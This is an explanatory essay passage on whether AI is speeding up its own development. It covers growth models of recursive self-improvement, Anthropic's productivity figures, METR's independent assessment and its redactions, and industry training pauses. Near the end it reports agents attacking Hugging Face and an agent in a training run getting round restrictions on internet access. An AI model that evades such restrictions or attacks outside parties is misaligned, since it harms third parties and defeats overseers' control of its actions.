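Researchers' guesses vary widely too. In a survey that Forethought cites, five AI researchers estimated how many times faster AI progress would be with 900 times as much labour, though none of them had worked with anything like that much. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with an average of 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average rose to 14.

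A company could run a better test by randomly assigning more researchers to some teams and more computing power to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, along with a less expensive version that adds AI labour instead of people. They also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Forethought gives several reasons why a fixed supply of chips might not stop acceleration. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need less computing power. They could also rely more on small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

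However, past progress may also have depended on growing computing power because each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy improvements. With a fixed number of chips, those improvements would run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that recent improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more computing power than was available. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected more chips, and they might have found different ones if they had expected a fixed supply.

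Training each new model also causes delay, since the largest runs take months. Forethought responds that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, they could train the next model three times as fast and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Acceleration could then continue, but would start later and build more slowly.

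### The strength of present feedback

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term recursive self-improvement because people define it in such different ways. They ask instead whether AI progress is strong enough to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training chips. Their answer depends on multiplying three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of ability × ability gained from more efficient algorithms > 1

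They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of all research inputs. They assume both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The least certain quantity is how much each extra point increases research effort. The feedback sustains acceleration if each point adds more than about 15% to that effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at this threshold would double research effort. With a return of 1, the doubled effort is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

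Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain gives an estimate for recent years of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by a little less than half, so acceleration would eventually stop if outside inputs stopped growing. Reaching the threshold would have required the staff's productivity to rise about twelvefold.

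Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the gain from coding agents is plausibly more than twofold, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research, so total research effort rises less than the productivity of the people doing it.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, with the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently, since companies now use far more computing power to run coding agents. Faster input growth would raise the threshold again.

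A different calculation in the paper suggests weaker feedback. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how much a more able model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. With the available estimates of that measure, the result reaches 15% only if running AI researchers takes up at least half of all research spending. No company has published its share, and the estimates are from 2023.

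These figures are averages over the recent past, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note that shares the paper's title, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) add that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

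Acceleration might also be narrow or brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Further improvements can't bring the total below 50, a twofold gain, unless AI also learns to improve the other process. AI might also become much better at work with a clear score, such as optimising algorithms, while improving less at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, though a narrow system could discover a method that helps everywhere.

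### Development cycles and networks of laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the problem like the spread of an infection. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In Burtsev's model, AI progress amplifies itself if each small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. The reproduction number is

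R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

where a is the strength of the feedback and χ is the share of it that survives testing and reaches the next model. Here σ measures how quickly research gets harder, and has nothing to do with substitution. In the simple growth model, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R_AI is r multiplied by χ. If r is 1.2 but only 70% of the potential gain reaches the successor, R_AI is 0.84 and small gains die away. A slow or unreliable evaluator can therefore prevent acceleration even when the agents produce good ideas.

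In this model, more money, chips or staff would speed up progress without changing R_AI, so a rapid rise in benchmark scores doesn't show that AI is amplifying its own progress. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. If R_AI is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, however many researchers the company has.

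Burtsev illustrates the model with a frontier that gets harder to approach. He places human-level AI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way. He chose these values for illustration, and the results are not forecasts.

| Feedback strength, a | Years to the halfway mark | Years to the 80% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
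| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a = 0.5, R_AI never reaches 1, but the feedback still brings the 80% mark forward by 22 years. With a = 3, R_AI rises slightly above 1 and then falls back before the halfway mark, but the lead remains. In every case, growing difficulty eventually ends the amplification. A scientific breakthrough could move the frontier outwards and start another period of amplification.

Laboratories can also amplify progress together when none could do so alone. Suppose a gain of 1 unit at either of two laboratories produces a gain of 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other, which copies or buys its discoveries. If both start with a gain of 1 unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next cycle. Measuring feedback within a single laboratory would miss this effect.

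### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development without causing a runaway acceleration. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that the self-improvement loop loses some of its gains in each cycle, and that the losses grow as companies add more agents and computing power.

His main reason is that agents are good at improving one number, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially in gaining it without damaging other abilities. He compares the present excitement to the excitement around AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, which never changed his work as a researcher.

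Lambert also doubts that a company can usefully direct 10,000 agents at one problem. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to give them worthwhile tasks. He thinks a researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but that few people could come up with 300 to 400 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same trouble soon. Companies will also keep people in charge of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so the agents' projects will have to compete for it like any other research.

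Optimists can accept most of these frictions and still expect acceleration. The growth model already represents duplicated work with a low λ. Even with λ = 0.3, 900 times as many researchers would make progress almost eight times as fast at first. Whether progress then accelerated would depend on β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, and Lambert doesn't estimate it for AI. He cites the fall in patents per person since the nineteenth century, but this is weak evidence about software that can add researchers by running more copies.

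Forethought would also answer that people need not manage the agents once AI can do all of the research, including choosing the tasks. This assumes the ability that Lambert doubts, and the shadow evaluations gave some support to his doubt. As for control over computing power, Burtsev notes that competition can lead companies to delegate more of the work to AI. A company that feared falling behind might give its agents more chips and fewer human checks.

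Part of the disagreement may be about how to measure progress. Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. On the Epoch index, steady exponential growth in software efficiency appears as a straight line, because each doubling adds the same number of points. His prediction could therefore be right on that scale even if efficiency kept doubling at a constant rate. Only an upward bend in the index, without faster growth in chips or spending, would clearly count against his prediction.

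### Chips, power and construction

AI can also increase the supply of chips, which this section has so far treated as fixed or growing independently of AI. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which help train better models. In Cunningham and colleagues' wider model, the strengths of the software and economic loops add together. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through computing power and data add 0.5, the total is above 1 and progress accelerates, even though the software loop alone would die out.

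AI engineers could also design better chips. Forethought estimates that r has historically been about 7 for computer hardware, and was about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that these figures may be too high. These values mean that the price of computing power halved about five to seven times with each doubling of cumulative research spending. By this measure, returns have diminished less in hardware research than in most software research.

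Hardware improvements nevertheless take longer to have an effect. A company can copy a better training program to all its machines within hours, but it has to manufacture a better chip, install it, and provide power and cooling. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because those loops are slower.

Growth in physical computing power also accounts for a large share of the present growth in effective computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips provide 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year. If spending stopped growing, the multiple would be 4.5. If physical computing power stopped growing altogether, it would be 3, and AI would have to speed up software progress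 considerably just to maintain the present pace.

Spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, since that would multiply it almost a hundredfold in five years. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI investment may outgrow what the economy can support. Local opposition is a more immediate obstacle. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

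Burtsev's model gives an idea of how long physical growth could hold back a faster software loop. In one scenario, moving from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing power, and the supply grows by 25 to 30% a year. If the world reaches human-level AI with twice the computing power that level requires, the supply takes about 16 years to reach what superintelligence requires, while the software would be ready in 12. With eight times the requirement, the world would have enough chips before the software was ready. The spare capacity that exists when AI takes over research could therefore matter as much as the speed of new construction, though these numbers are illustrative too.

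## How much AI has sped up AI development inside companies

AI companies offer a more direct test of premise 5 than any growth model, because their staff already use AI to build its successors. If the premise holds, the companies' models should be improving faster than before. Public claims about this often confuse four quantities:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- how much more each person gets done with AI than without it
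- how fast the company's models improve, compared with an earlier period
- how much of any change in that pace AI caused

### From code to faster progress

AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much. Suppose a company's engineers each work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of them writing code. AI then takes over 90% of the code, and each engineer needs 2 hours to direct the AI and check its code. They finish a week's work in 32 hours, so they are 1.25 times as productive.

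If the supply of chips is fixed and labor can substitute for chips as easily as Forethought's simulations assume, total research effort is multiplied by the square root of 1.25, an increase of about 12%. The extra effort affects only software, which Forethought estimates accounts for about half of recent progress, so the AI company's models improve about 6% faster.

The same calculation gives much larger effects when people become several times as productive:

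| Individual productivity | Research effort | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.12 times | 1.06 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Duplicated work would lower these figures. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the pace could not exceed 1.5 times its old level even if staff were infinitely productive.

### Anthropic's figures for code and productivity

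Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

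Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic saved that much research time only if someone would otherwise have made them.

The code also seems to be getting better. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of work can shift the rate. Many Anthropic staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

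The main evidence on individual productivity comes from staff's own estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI systems as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considers this very unlikely. A person who writes code four times as fast may be only slightly faster at everything else.

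METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low at the time, but based this on other evidence.

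Outsiders had no way to check Anthropic's figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that they were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to measure the pace of improvement and find its causes. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

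The evaluators held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers, spending on agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

The data on unreleased models matter because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR dated each model by when most of the company's employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

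### Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate

METR measured Anthropic's models with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that their scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

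This is roughly the upward bend in the index that would count against Lambert's prediction of steady, linear progress. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research usually has diminishing returns and progress has depended on growing computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay by thezvi that quotes much of the assessment.

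The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

### The choice of baseline

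METR says it may have overstated the acceleration, and one possible reason it lists is that 2023 to 2025 was an unusually slow period. A slow earlier period raises the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's normal rate was 14 points a year, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 using that rate instead.

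METR got a lower ratio, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide to real progress.

A single large jump could also look like a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos Preview scored so far above earlier models that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined it separately. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new class of larger models. If so, the jump might have come from extra computing power, and progress might return to a slower pace with later models. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its version of the index compared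 with Epoch's independent tests.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model, put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. The newer models make a one-time jump less likely, because their scores also lie above the old trend. However, three more models over a few months are still a short record for inferring a lasting change.

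### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since then. If the contributions simply add together and AI's share is 80%, METR's range for the overall pace implies the following:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Added by AI | Pace without that addition |
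|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.24 | 1.06 times |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.4 times |

At the central estimate, the additional help from AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2). A comparison with a company that had no AI would give a higher figure, because Anthropic's staff were already using coding agents for part of the earlier period.

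The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports both accounts, which could be true of different teams.

Rising spending on computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments and pay for more agents, which might raise the pace even if each unit of research effort achieved no more than before. METR saw data on most of these inputs, but the public cannot see how it weighed them.

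Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model in October estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was about twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people gave little thought to their votes and a person's speed is different from a company's.

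A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling of the overall pace could both be true. In the earlier calculation, a real twelvefold gain makes models improve about 2.2 times as fast. But that figure depends on how easily extra labour can replace computing power, which nobody has measured well.

### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

The doubling came mostly from AI helping people, who still chose much of the research direction. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

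METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR wrote that because no bottlenecks have been observed, there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. thezvi goes further, arguing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that AI will soon do the parts of research it now only assists with, and that any remaining work will not limit progress.

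A doubling is consistent with premise 5 but does not establish it. If coding agents doubled the speed of research once and later agents added nothing, progress would continue at twice the old rate without accelerating again. For each generation to speed up the next, the rate has to keep rising, for example from 2 to 3 and then 5 times the original rate, without faster growth in money, chips or staff. METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which it gives as one reason its estimate may be too low. Anthropic's inputs were also growing throughout the period, so the doubling does not directly give an estimate of r.

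### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, but readers have to rely on its judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Even full disclosure might not have shown how much AI had sped up development, since much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

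Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not reached a conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

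Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and give other labs a "roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

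A METR team has had access similar to an Anthropic employee's since October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This arrangement, which is separate from the assessment, could produce a longer series of measurements. That would test premise 5 better than one estimate, provided METR can publish enough of them.

### Anthropic's August risk report

A lot can depend on what a company leaves out of a public report, as the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered improvements in its models.

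In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate for that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

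METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the newer assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

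Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. A company in that position may want investors to believe its technology is improving quickly, but it may also want to avoid announcing that it has crossed a safety threshold. Its incentives could therefore distort its published figures in either direction.

### Ratings of how much research AI does

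In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. It includes the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude is in charge of the work while people supervise it. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any bias in how Claude judges research could affect the result.

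Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year, as thezvi reports. But even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74) if the other 74% took as long as before. Claude may also have started with the easiest parts, so the rest could be much harder to take over.

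OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI measured this itself. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

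By these definitions, neither company has an AI that does its research without people. The intern takes on clearly specified tasks, and Claude leads under supervision. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly assists.

### Checkable tasks and real research

The stronger measurements all cover work with a clear result. AECI combines benchmarks that a program can score, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for that reason. If companies train their models mainly on problems with checkable answers, AECI could rise quickly while the models' ability to choose research questions improves slowly. METR says this is another way it may have overstated the acceleration.

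In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes a similar argument from OpenAI's data, reading the company's results on real research tasks as flat even as other scores rose. One reply is that the most useful part of AI research may itself be checkable. Training speed and error on held-out text are both easy to score, and improving them could produce a better model even if the AI never learned to choose an important problem. METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' effects on the real world.

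Both results could be right. AI might double the pace of work that can be scored and leave other work almost unchanged. Progress would continue in this way while scored work was what limited a laboratory, and would slow once unscored work took up most of the remaining time.

### Pauses in training

People can also choose to slow self-improvement. While METR was doing its work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

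Some companies had already paused parts of their work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got round restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also announced in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

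A pause in training loses more progress as research speeds up. If models are improving at twice their old rate, a two-week halt in progress loses as much as a four-week halt would have before. The real loss is usually smaller, because researchers can do other work while one type of training is paused. Anthropic finished training two of its unreleased models between August and October, despite its own pause.

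A regular pause after each generation would have a larger effect on runaway acceleration. Suppose successive doublings of software efficiency would take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, so that any number of them would fit into two years. If the company spends one month checking each new model before using it for research, the intervals become 13, 7, 4 and 2.5 months. Progress still accelerates, but no doubling can take less than a month, however capable the AI engineers become.

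This limit would last only as long as companies kept to it, and a company that skipped the check would gain a month on its rivals in every generation. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic thinks a halt by one company would change which company leads but have no wider effect.
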